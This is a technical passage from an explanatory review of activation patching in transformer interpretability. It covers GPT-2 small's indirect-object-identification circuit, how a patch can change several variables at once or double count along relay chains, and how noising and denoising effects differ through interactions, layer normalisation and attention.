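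The researchers then compared what five of the heads read and write, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary more. The write subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more, and the read subspaces overlapped about as much or slightly less. They conclude that the heads largely write to different subspaces, though they call the effects very weak. For a second behaviour in the same layer, attending to the last punctuation mark or line break, the write subspaces were somewhat more similar than random ones.

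Chance-level overlap between two heads in GPT-2 small would still come to about five dimensions out of 64, so heads that overlap at that level are not separate. Overlap is also easiest to avoid within a single layer, because one layer's heads in GPT-2 could exactly fill the stream without overlapping. We therefore can't infer much from a single-layer result about overlap between layers, where some overlap is unavoidable.

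This result is compatible with the S-inhibition result because the two groups of heads have different functions. The four S-inhibition heads pass the same information to the same readers. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that previous-token behaviour is spread over several heads so that the model can carry forward more information than a single head could read. If so, it would be useful for the heads to write different information to different places, even though they attend to the same token. A shared attention pattern would then not be enough to show that two heads write along the same direction.

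### Channels and traffic

Weights show which connections are possible, and Wang states that his map shows these potential connections, not the information that passes through them. Even a head that is well aligned with a reader passes nothing useful to it when the input has nothing relevant for the head to attend to. The MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small also has a possible connection that goes unused. Makelov and colleagues could make this MLP write along the position direction with a specially chosen patch, but on unpatched IOI sentences, its output along the direction that governs the name movers' attention depends only weakly on the order of the names.

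Maps made from weights can also miss channels that the model uses. Even with the 30 strongest connections of each kind, Yamagiwa and colleagues' diagram left out some that earlier work on the IOI circuit had found. For instance, the output matrices of duplicate-token and induction heads overlap little with the key matrices of S-inhibition heads. Low overlap would be expected if the signal occupies only one or two of 64 dimensions.

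There is some evidence that neurons with aligned directions also have correlated activations. Wang examined pairs in GPT-2 small where the earlier neuron's write direction and the later neuron's read direction have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5. On natural text, the activations of these pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. But very few neurons have such partners, and most pairs are no more aligned than chance would predict.

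A head's output also changes with the context, even though its weights stay the same. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, averaged each head's attention between types of token over a large body of text, and treated any departure from the average as specific to the context. Early in the training of three Pythia models, replacing every head with its average did not increase the loss on real text. This stopped being true around the time the models learned to copy from earlier in the text. A researcher therefore has to run a fully trained model on the relevant inputs to find out which of the possible channels carry anything.

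The heads in GPT-2 small must share some directions, because the residual stream has too few dimensions for each head to have a separate subspace. It is a stronger claim that several heads write the same variable along the same direction on real inputs, and of the groups discussed here, only the four S-inhibition heads have good evidence for it. Makelov and colleagues tested this by projecting every head's output onto one direction over a set of sentences. The same test could be applied to other groups once someone has found a direction to test. Heads that share a direction can still have additive effects, as A and B did with the linear reader.

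## What else a patched activation carries

A patching score measures the effect of one variable, such as the position of a name, only if the patched value differs from the original in that variable alone. In a transformer, the two often differ in other ways too. A head in GPT-2 small can write to 64 dimensions, which is enough to carry several variables at once. Its output may also repeat information an earlier head computed. A patch to the residual stream replaces everything earlier components wrote there. The score still correctly measures the patch's effect, but a researcher can easily attribute that effect to the wrong variable or component.

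### Several variables in one output

Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name both by marking the place where it first occurred and by marking the name itself. The two signals point to the same word in an ordinary IOI sentence, so they made sentences that separate them. They patched the outputs of all four heads from each kind of sentence into the original and measured the logit difference. The table gives their results for the original sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

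| Names in the sentence that supplies the outputs | Position signal | Name signal | Logit difference after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | original | original | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | original | unrelated | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | original | inverted | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | inverted | original | −0.99 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob | inverted | unrelated | −1.96 |
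| Mary and John … Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.16 |

Patching from "John and Mary … John" makes the model favour "John", even though the right answer is "Mary" both there and in the original sentence. The repeated name comes first in "John and Mary … John", so the heads' position signal steers attention away from the first name. In the original sentence, the first name is "Mary", so the patched signal steers attention away from the right answer.

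A small example shows how a single pair of prompts can mislead. Suppose a head writes two numbers, $p$ for position and $n$ for name, and the output is $2p + n$. If both numbers rise by 1 between the prompts, patching the head changes the output by 3. A researcher who thinks the pair varies only position will credit all 3 to position. A pair that varies only $p$ by 1 gives a change of 2, and a pair that varies only $n$ by 1 gives a change of 1. If $p$ rose by 1 and $n$ fell by 1, the output would change by 1, and position would look half as important as it is. The change in output is always $2\Delta p + \Delta n$, so two pairs are enough to find both coefficients, provided the changes in one pair are not a multiple of the changes in the other.

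The real heads nearly match this example. Wang and colleagues fitted their six results with $2.31p + 0.99n$, where $p$ is the position signal and $n$ is the name signal. Each is 1 if original and −1 if inverted, and $n$ is 0 for an unrelated name. The formula's average error is less than 0.3. Inverting both signals lowers the logit difference by 6.71, while inverting position alone lowers it by 4.54. A researcher who inverted both and attributed the whole change to position would overstate the effect of position by nearly half.

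Other researchers have since built on the distinction between position and name. In their experiment with head 8.10, Merullo and colleagues controlled only the position signal, because the output they inserted contained no information about the names in the sentence. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats position and name as separate variables in its IOI task and uses sentences that invert either or both.

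The label "position" was too vague, though. Wang and colleagues expected the signal to depend mostly on the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name. When they took the heads' outputs from sentences with a longer opening, which shifts both mentions equally, the logit difference hardly changed (3.57 against 3.56). This rules out absolute position. But their templates always join the two names with "and", so when the repeated name comes before "and", it is also farther from its second mention. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* that the signal depends on whether the repeated name comes before or after "and". In terms of the example, the head wrote a third variable that always changed along with $p$, so $p$'s coefficient included its effect.

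Most heads probably carry more than one variable over a wide range of text. Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few directions from a large learned set, on GPT-2 small's attention outputs. After inspecting the ten directions most closely tied to each of the 144 heads, they estimated by eye that at least 90 per cent of the heads have several unrelated roles. This suggests that a head with one clear role in IOI sentences is likely to have others in other text.

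### Components that pass on earlier results

Suppose node A computes a value, node B copies it, and only B feeds directly into the output. Both nodes are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising A also changes B, so the output falls from 1 to 0. Noising B alone has the same effect. Each node therefore scores 1, and the scores add up to twice the total change in the output. In a chain of five such nodes, they would add up to five times the total change.

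In the AND network, only the noising scores added up to 2. Here, denoising either node also restores the whole output, so the double counting appears in both sweeps. Each score correctly predicts what happens when a researcher changes that node, but it is a mistake to treat the scores as shares of a total.

The IOI circuit contains a chain like this. The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they have to get its position from other heads. Wang and colleagues suspected that the duplicate-token and induction heads supply it, and replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with an altered position signal. This lowered the logit difference at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Adding the two effects would therefore give at least 188 per cent of the S-inhibition heads' effect, although the same signal passes through both stages.

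A head that relays information may pass on only part of it. When Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, the effect was less than 8 per cent of that from patching the S-inhibition heads. The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so they may read the name directly from there. *InversionView* (2024) gives similar evidence for one of these heads. Its method trains a second model to generate inputs that produce nearly the same activation, so that a researcher can see what they have in common. For induction head 5.5, the generated inputs shared the position of the name's earlier occurrence but not the name. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes the duplicate-token heads as writing both the position and the name. Both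 claims can be true because they concern different heads, and a head can also write a variable that has little effect on the answer.

Single-node scores also can't always distinguish a node that relays a signal from one that amplifies it. Suppose node A has the value 1 on the clean input and node B copies half of it. In one network, a third node copies the other half, and the output is the sum of the two copies. In another, half of A reaches the output directly, and B adds the rest. In both networks, patching A changes the output by 1 and patching B changes it by 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for such cases because it can test the direct connection from A to the output.

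### Patching the whole stream

A patch to the residual stream combines these problems. The change it makes at one position after layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta x_\ell = \Delta e + \sum_{k=0}^{\ell}\Big(\sum_i \Delta h_{k,i} + \Delta m_k\Big)$$

where $\Delta$ marks the difference between the two prompts. Later components respond only to the total. If two heads contribute 3 and 1 to this change along some direction, the result is the same as if they had contributed 2 and 2, or 6 and −2. No score from this patch can show which it was. Patching a single direction of the stream has the same problem. When several heads write along it, as the S-inhibition heads do along the position direction, the patch replaces their combined contribution.

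In *Attribution Patching*, for example, Nanda (2023) used the clean sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and a corrupted version in which Mary gives the bag. He denoised the residual stream at each position before each layer. In the early layers, patching at the giver's name restored the answer. In layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last word, where the S-inhibition heads act.

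The scores at the giver's name hardly change over the first seven layers, although several groups of heads are active there. This is possible because the two sentences are identical up to that name, and a component can only read from its own position and earlier ones. If we make the stream at the giver's name clean before layer 3, every later component at that position computes what it would in the clean run, so the stream there is also clean before layer 4. If we patch before layer 4 instead, the only difference is that layer 3's heads at later positions have read the corrupted stream at the giver's name rather than the clean one. Neighbouring scores can therefore differ only through what one layer's heads carry from the giver's name to later positions. If the prompts also differ at earlier positions, what the layer's heads bring in from there matters too.

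Patching before layer 0 replaces the giver's embedding, which turns the corrupted sentence into the clean one. The score must therefore be exactly 1, although no component has run yet. The duplicate-token and induction heads then detect the repeated name at this position, but the scores don't reflect this. Summing the scores over layers would count the same information repeatedly.

Nanda says that this experiment tracks where the information about the giver goes, not what the model does with it. He describes another mechanism that would fit the same results. Heads in layers 7 and 8 could copy the giver's name to the last word, and later heads could then copy every earlier name except that one. The model would detect the repetition at the last word instead of at the giver's name. The stream scores alone don't count against this mechanism in GPT-2 small, but the other evidence about the duplicate-token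 and induction heads does.

One could try to divide a stream patch among its writers with a linear approximation. Nanda's attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch as

$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

where $a$ is the activation, $M$ is the output measure, and the derivative comes from the corrupted run. For the heads of a single layer, the estimates add up to the estimate for the layer's whole attention output. They don't add up across layers, because the estimate for a head in layer 7 already includes the effect of its signal on heads in layer 8. This is the same double counting as in a chain of copies. On the IOI task, Nanda found that the approximation worked well for head outputs but badly for patches to the whole stream. He attributes this largely to layer normalisation, since a patch that replaces the whole stream is too large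 a change for a linear approximation.

### How the prompt pair decides what the patch changes

Researchers control which variables change together mainly through their choice of prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, "The Colosseum is in", patching from an Italian version traces the language of the prompt, while patching from "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark. To find what determines which fact the model retrieves, they suggest comparing a prompt that ends in "in the city of" with one that ends in "in the country of".

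Close pairs also cancel out many processes the researcher doesn't want to study. In *How to Think About Activation Patching*, an excerpt from his longer post, Nanda points out that an IOI sentence also triggers processes that recognise English text, detect that a name should come next, and raise the score of every name already mentioned. Most of these run the same way whichever name is repeated, so changing only that name cancels them out. Because a close pair can also cancel out something that matters, he recommends using several kinds of clean and corrupted input, each chosen to isolate one process. For example, a researcher might leave the duplicate-token and induction heads out of the IOI circuit if they patched those heads only from sentences that changed the repeated name but not its position.

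The method of corruption also changed a finding about where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Meng and colleagues had located this recall in the early and middle MLP layers, using prompts corrupted by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with noise, and also by replacing the subject with another of the same kind, such as "The Colosseum". In each run, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at the subject's last token. The effect of restoring these outputs peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak was no longer prominent with a replaced subject. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject.

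Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into an unusual state, which may be part of the explanation. The two methods also change different variables. Noise can destroy the information that the subject is a landmark, while swapping one landmark for another keeps it. However, replacing tokens gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J.

Some recent preprints vary each part of the prompt separately. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies how models count letters, starting from the prompt "The number of a's in apple is". One corruption changes the word to "ada", another changes the letter to "p", and a third does both. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) does something similar for multiple-choice questions, where a model must pick the right content and give its symbol. One set of corrupted prompts swaps the correct symbol, and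 another swaps the correct content.

Even these designs leave some variables tied together. The correct count is 1 for "a" in "apple", 2 for "a" in "ada", 2 for "p" in "apple" and 0 for "p" in "ada", so all three corruptions change the answer. A node that carries the count should therefore react to all three, while one that carries the letter should react only when the letter changes. Replacing "apple" with a word such as "table" would help separate the word from the count, because both words contain one "a". However, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* keeps only pairs whose logit differences are more than 0.5 apart, which would probably exclude such a pair.

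Using the normalised score also favours prompt pairs with different answers, because the score divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences. For "Mary and John … John" and "John and Mary … John", this gap is close to zero, since "Mary" is the right answer to both. Wang and colleagues could use this pair because they reported the logit difference itself. When a pair has different answers, everything that depends on the answer changes along with the variable researchers want to study.

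However, a different result from different prompts isn't always evidence of a different mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models process meaningless sequences and repeat the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current pattern. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, plus a mixed sample. They found a circuit for each using ACDC, an automated method that removes the connections with the smallest patching effects. The circuits differed between bands, but they also differed between repeated runs on the same band. Connections found for one band also improved performance on the others, and the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model but the smallest.

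So comparing two lists of important components isn't enough. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing each circuit on the other condition's inputs. They didn't look for differences inside a component, where the position and name signals of an S-inhibition head would be. In their comparison, Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by patching the same heads each time and varying only the source sentence.

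### What prompt design can't separate

The task forces some variables to change together. In a sentence with only two names, "avoid the first name" and "attend to the second name" always pick out the same word, so patching between two such sentences can't show which of these a head writes. Adding a third name would separate them, but the model might then handle the sentence differently.

Comparing prompts also can't reveal a variable that stays the same in all of them. *InversionView* found almost no information in the output of induction head 5.9 when it considered only IOI-like sentences. One explanation it offers is that the head recognises this type of sentence and signals that one of the names has occurred before. The method couldn't detect such a signal because every sentence it compared repeats a name. More varied text would help, but many other things would then change too.

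Better prompts can't fix the double counting of relays. If B always copies A, the two have the same value on every prompt, and both will get the full score. Better prompts can't isolate one earlier write in a patch to the stream either, because the patch replaces the sum of them all with any prompts. To tell A from B, a researcher has to change one while holding the other fixed, or patch only one of the connections between them and the output.

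## How a node's effect depends on the other nodes

Even when a patch changes only one variable, its effect may depend on what the rest of the network is computing. The second premise behind the usual interpretation of a patching score is that it does not. Researchers can test this premise by noising and denoising the same node. Both procedures swap the same two values, but the rest of the network is in a different state in each. If that state did not matter, the two scores would be equal. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the difference between the scores the interaction. They measured it for every attention head in several models, and in the IOI circuit it is often larger than the noising score.

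### The four runs

The input can affect the output through a node M or through M's bypass, which is every route that doesn't pass through M. Every node in a transformer has a bypass, because the residual stream carries earlier outputs past it. For an attention head, the bypass also includes routes through the other heads in its layer. The residual stream adds M's output to what the bypass carries, and later components respond to the sum.

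Let $Y(m,b)$ be the output when M is in state $m$ and the bypass is in state $b$, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. The clean run gives $Y(1,1)$ and the corrupted run gives $Y(0,0)$. Noising M gives $Y(0,1)$, and denoising M gives $Y(1,0)$. The noising effect $N$ and the denoising effect $D$ are then

$$N = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1), \qquad D = Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)$$

and the interaction is the difference between them:

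$$I = N - D = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1) - Y(1,0) + Y(0,0)$$

The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. A positive interaction means making M clean raises the output more when the rest of the network is also clean.

The earlier examples of nodes that write to a shared sum $s$ give these values for node A:

| What the later component computes | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
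|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(s,1)$, two nodes | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $\max(s-1,0)$, two nodes | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| $s/2$, two nodes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $\min(\max(s-1,0),1)$, three nodes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With three nodes, the interaction is zero even though A's effect depends on the other two. If exactly one of them is clean, making A clean raises the output from 0 to 1. The four runs don't reveal this because the bypass is either fully clean or fully corrupted in each run. An interaction of zero is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it seems.

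These quantities come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a cause's effect among the routes it takes. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow the statistician Tyler VanderWeele, who calls the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect. But Judea Pearl, who introduced the term "natural indirect effect", used it for what VanderWeele calls the pure indirect effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues' claim that the natural indirect effect contains interaction is therefore true of the noising effect, but not of the quantity Pearl defined.

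A "pure" effect still depends on the background. *Decomposition of the Total Effect for Two Mediators* (2020) defines pure indirect effects for a treatment that acts through two intermediate variables, one of which may affect the other. To find the effect through the first, it keeps the treatment at its reference level everywhere else and lets the second variable respond to the first. Denoising does the same, with the corrupted input as the reference. A different corrupted sentence would change the background and could change the score. The same equation can be written as $N = D + I$ or $D = N - I$, so the algebra doesn't make either $D$ or $N$ the node's real contribution.

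### Interaction as curvature

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction depends on how much the two inputs change the node, how much they change its bypass, and how curved the rest of the computation is. Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between M's clean and corrupted writes, and $\delta_B$ the same difference for the bypass. Then

$$I = \delta_M^\top\,\bar H\,\delta_B$$

where $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream. It is an average over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs. A second derivative measures how much a slope changes, so this formula measures how much the bypass changes the slope along which M acts.

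Suppose the output is $s^2$, where M contributes 1 to $s$ on the clean input and the bypass contributes 3, and both contribute 0 on the corrupted input. The clean output is 16. Noising M lowers it to 9, an effect of 7. Denoising M raises the output from 0 to 1, an effect of 1. The difference between the two effects, 6, is the interaction. It equals M's change (1) times the bypass's change (3) times the second derivative of $s^2$ (2).

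If the downstream computation is affine, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum, the second derivatives are zero and there is no interaction. The interaction is also zero if the two inputs give M the same value, or if later components process M and its bypass separately and add the results. In the three-node example, the interaction is zero only because the function bends upwards at $s=1$ and downwards at $s=2$, and the two bends cancel in the average.

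The formula also explains why the size of the interaction depends on the prompts. If both changes are half as large and the curvature stays the same, the interaction falls to a quarter, while the part of the effect from a constant slope only halves. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested part of this by gradually moving the patched activation of each of six IOI heads from its clean to its corrupted value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

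*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026), a single-author preprint on removing components by editing their weights, reaches a similar formula by a different derivation. The interaction between edits in two different layers is again an average of mixed second derivatives. It arises because the earlier edit changes the later component's input, and therefore how much the later edit removes.

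Khemais also worked out how an attention head responds to a small change at an earlier position $j$:

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial u_j} = p_j W_V + p_j\,(v_j - o)\,\frac{(W_K^\top q)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Here $u_j$ is the normalised stream at position $j$, $v_j$ is the value there, and $p_j$ is the head's attention to that position. The head's weighted average of values is $o$, its query is $q$, its key and value matrices are $W_K$ and $W_V$, and its dimension is $d_h$. The first term is the effect of the change in the value, and the second is the effect of the change in attention. Both terms are proportional to $p_j$, so small changes at a position where $p_j$ is currently near zero barely affect the head's output. Other nodes affect $p_j$ through the query and keys, so they also affect how much a write at position $j$ changes that output.

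The limits from such formulas are currently far too loose to show in advance that an interaction must be small, so researchers have to measure interactions by running the model. Khemais derived an upper limit on a head's response from the weights alone and checked it at 12 places in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The limit always held, but it was typically more than 100,000 times the largest measured response.

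### Layer normalisation and attention

Most of the compiled Tracr models have no interaction between nodes, because each variable has its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In the 30 of 129 models that do have interaction, it can arise when an operation combines a node's output with something else that differs between the inputs, such as when it compares two counts. Even in these models, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a node changed the output.

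In a trained transformer, one component's effect can depend on another's output even when they write in perpendicular directions, because layer normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole residual stream. Suppose one component writes 3 along one direction, another writes 4 along a perpendicular direction, and nothing else is in the stream. The stream has length $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. If we ignore mean subtraction and constant factors, normalisation scales the first write to 3/5. Removing the second component reduces the length to 3 and raises the scaled first write to 1, even though the first component's output hasn't changed.

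Suppose a later component reads only the first direction, and both components write 0 on the corrupted input. Noising the first component then has an effect of 0.6 and denoising it has an effect of 1, so the interaction is −0.4. Noising the second component has an effect of −0.4, even though that component writes nothing in the first direction. Denoising the second component has no effect, because there is nothing in the first direction for it to shrink.

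The coupling is weaker when other writes make up most of the stream. If a third component writes 12 along another perpendicular direction, the stream has length 13 and the first write becomes 3/13, or 0.231. Removing the write of 4 raises this by only about 5 per cent, to 0.243. Normalisation should therefore matter most when a patch changes the length of the stream a lot, as patches to large writes or several nodes at once can do.

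In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed normalisation to test how much of the problem comes from it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing the varying divisors with fixed averages, one normalisation step at a time. The final loss on a filtered set of ordinary text was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's.

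They then measured the direct effect of each attention head on the logit of the correct next token, ignoring any changes in later components. A common shortcut estimates this effect while keeping the original divisor. In GPT-2 small, the shortcut's average error was 49 per cent of the average size of the true effect (95 per cent confidence interval, 30 to 66 per cent). In the model without normalisation, the error was zero. The error may be smaller for a logit difference, because part of the rescaling affects both answers equally and cancels out.

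But removing normalisation didn't make the whole network closer to linear. On 480 IOI prompts, Baroni and colleagues compared the measured effects of patching the residual stream with the linear estimates from attribution patching. The estimates were no better in the model without normalisation. Nanda had largely blamed layer normalisation for the poor estimates of whole-stream patches. This result counts against that explanation, at least in GPT-2 small. The remaining nonlinearity must come from attention and the MLP layers.

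With attention, a node's effect can consist entirely of its interaction with another node. Suppose a name mover writes $wv$, where $w$ is its attention to the first name, and $v$ is 1 if that name is "Mary" and 0 otherwise. An S-inhibition head raises $w$ from 0.5 to 0.9. In the clean sentence, where the first name is Mary, noising the S-inhibition head lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.5, an effect of 0.4. In a corrupted sentence about Alice, Bob and Carol, $v$ is 0, so restoring the S-inhibition head has no effect, because it only raises attention to a name that isn't Mary.

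### Two rankings of the same heads

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in a model by average noising effect and again by average denoising effect. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word between singular and plural. On IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it replaced all the names with unrelated ones (pABC sentences). The correlation was even lower in some larger models, down to 0.15 for IOI with pABC sentences in GPT-2 medium.

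The researchers attribute the differences between tasks to how similar the two prompts are in meaning, which the number of changed words measures poorly. In the greater-than task, the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The corrupted prompt changes only the last two digits of the starting year, to 01, but the correlation was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. The formula suggests that similarity is better measured by how far the activations move between the two prompts and how curved the computation is between those activations.

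A low correlation across all heads can also exaggerate the problem. Most heads have little to do with a given task, and small differences can reshuffle heads whose scores are all close to zero. In the IOI circuit, however, the heads that matter most also change places. These are averages over 1,000 sentence pairs with pABC corruption, in units of logit difference:

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
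|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.197 | 0.794 | 0.991 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
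| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, but ranks only twelfth by noising. Head 9.6 ranks second by denoising and 142nd by noising. Its noising effect is negative, so a researcher who saw only this score would conclude that the head works against the right answer, although denoising it strongly favours "Mary". The rankings differ partly because other heads change their outputs when a name mover's output changes, and make up for some of the loss.

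The heads that detect the repeated name have the opposite pattern. All nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads are among the top 26 by noising, but only induction head 5.5 is by denoising. S-inhibition head 8.6 ranks first by noising but only 133rd by denoising. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain the low denoising effects of the nine earlier heads by pointing out that a pABC sentence has no repeated name for the mechanism to work on. Another, simpler reason is that even if restoring one of these heads redirects a name mover's attention, the name mover copies "Alice" or "Bob", which does little to raise "Mary" relative to "John".

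The interaction therefore depends on both the head and the pair of prompts. When the researchers swapped the two names instead of replacing them, most of the interaction disappeared. All four induction heads were then outside the top 26 by both noising and denoising, including 5.5, which ranks second by noising with pABC sentences. This is probably because the swap leaves the position of the repeated name unchanged, so these heads write nearly the same signal for both sentences. The two rankings agree closely here only because the induction heads are missing from the top of both, so agreement between noising and denoising doesn't show that a researcher has found the whole circuit.

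The effects also vary a lot between sentences. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs was larger than the magnitude of the average effect. The averages are precise because there are 1,000 pairs, but they are poor predictors of a head's effect on any one pair.

### Interactions within groups

Most studies use single-node scores to choose a set of nodes and then patch the whole set. This adds interactions between the nodes in the set. Let $N(A)$ and $N(B)$ be the effects of noising A and B separately, and $N(A,B)$ the effect of noising both. The cross-interaction is

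$$x(A,B) = N(A,B) - N(A) - N(B)$$

The cross-interaction $x(A,B)$ has the opposite sign convention from the single-node interaction $I$. A positive $I$ means that a node's effect is higher when the rest of the network is clean, while a positive $x(A,B)$ means that A's effect is higher once B is corrupted. In the two-node network with $\min(s,1)$, the same redundancy gives A an interaction of −1 with its bypass and a cross-interaction of +1 with B.

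Three nodes need a term for each pair and another for all three together:

$$N(A,B,C) = N(A)+N(B)+N(C)+x(A,B)+x(A,C)+x(B,C)+x(A,B,C)$$

In the three-node example, each single effect is 0 and each pair has a cross-interaction of 1, so the pair terms sum to 3. Noising all three nodes lowers the output by 1, so the three-way interaction is −2. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, plus all the larger groups, so a sweep over single heads leaves out most of the terms that could matter.

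A large cross-interaction (−2.52) between the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and the other 118 heads explains the earlier result that replacing all 144 heads lowers the logit difference less than replacing only the circuit (3.68 against 4.75). This order held for 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, so a few odd sentences can't explain it. Replacing the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit has already been replaced. These heads therefore help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit has been replaced.

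This matters for the usual test of a circuit, which replaces everything outside the circuit and measures how much performance drops. The drop is the noising effect of the outside heads, 1.44 in this case. It applies only while the circuit is clean, so it doesn't measure what those heads do when part of the circuit fails.

Cross-interactions between individual heads can help explain a single-node score. Vaidvanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine heads that detect the repeated name, and all 36 cross-interactions were negative. We would expect this from a chain, because after one link is corrupted, corrupting another destroys less of the signal. In the earlier example where B copies A, noising either node lowers the metric by 1 and noising both also lowers it by 1, so the cross-interaction is −1. No signal bypasses A in that example, so A's interaction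 with its bypass is zero and the single-node measure misses the double counting completely.

The S-inhibition heads have positive cross-interactions with both negative name movers. Head 10.7, for example, lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 when head 8.6 is noised. The negative head depends on 8.6 much as a name mover does, so its harmful effect shrinks without 8.6, and the two heads are not redundant. The single-node interaction is positive for both the negative name movers and the heads that detect the repeated name, so it can't distinguish these two relationships.

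### Evidence from other tasks and models

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found cross-interactions of both signs among the first four MLP layers of GPT-2 small in the greater-than task. Replacing layer 1's output with an average from prompts whose starting year ends in 01 lowered their score by 0.374, and doing the same to layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so the two layers are partly redundant. Layer 0 had negative cross-interactions with each of the next three layers, as expected if they depend on its output.

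In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) found a similar excess in Llama2-7B, a much larger model. They studied how the model combines the pieces of a split word, such as "po" followed by "or". They paired split words that the model combined successfully with ones it didn't, and patched activations from the successful run into the failed one. They measured how closely the model's state near the end matched its state when given the successful word whole, and scored each patch by the share of the gap between the two runs that it closed.

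Patching head 27 of layer 1 closed 17 per cent of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7 per cent. If these effects were additive, patching all three would close 24 per cent, but it closed 39 per cent. Patching the layer's whole attention output closed 53 per cent. The three heads run in parallel and can't affect one another's outputs, so the excess must come from later components or from the score. Busigin and Pinter measured the match with cosine similarity, which isn't a linear function of the stream, so the score could account for some of the excess.

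Khemais tested for interactions on IOI sentences in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by zeroing the outputs of one attention head and one MLP layer, separately and together. The test was possible for three of the five sentence pairs. In these, the joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 7, 12 and 33 per cent of their combined size. Khemais found no simple rule for predicting whether the joint effect would be larger or smaller than the sum. Three pairs is a very small sample, and zeroing an output is different from patching in one from another sentence, but the result is some evidence that interactions on this task also occur in models other than GPT-2.

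A small total interaction can also be the sum of larger interactions that partly cancel. Khemais removed groups of components spanning several layers from five small transformers trained on an artificial task, and compared the results with predictions that treated the components as independent. The median error was 0.30 logits. The part due to interactions between layers had a median size of 0.59 logits, but it often had the opposite sign from the rest of the error, which made the total smaller.

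Some effects do add up. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used path patching on ten neurons in MLP layer 10 of GPT-2 small, so that the change reached the logits only by the direct route. Patching the neurons together had the same effect as the sum of their separate effects. This fits the curvature formula, since the direct route skips the last layer's attention and MLP and includes little except the final normalisation.

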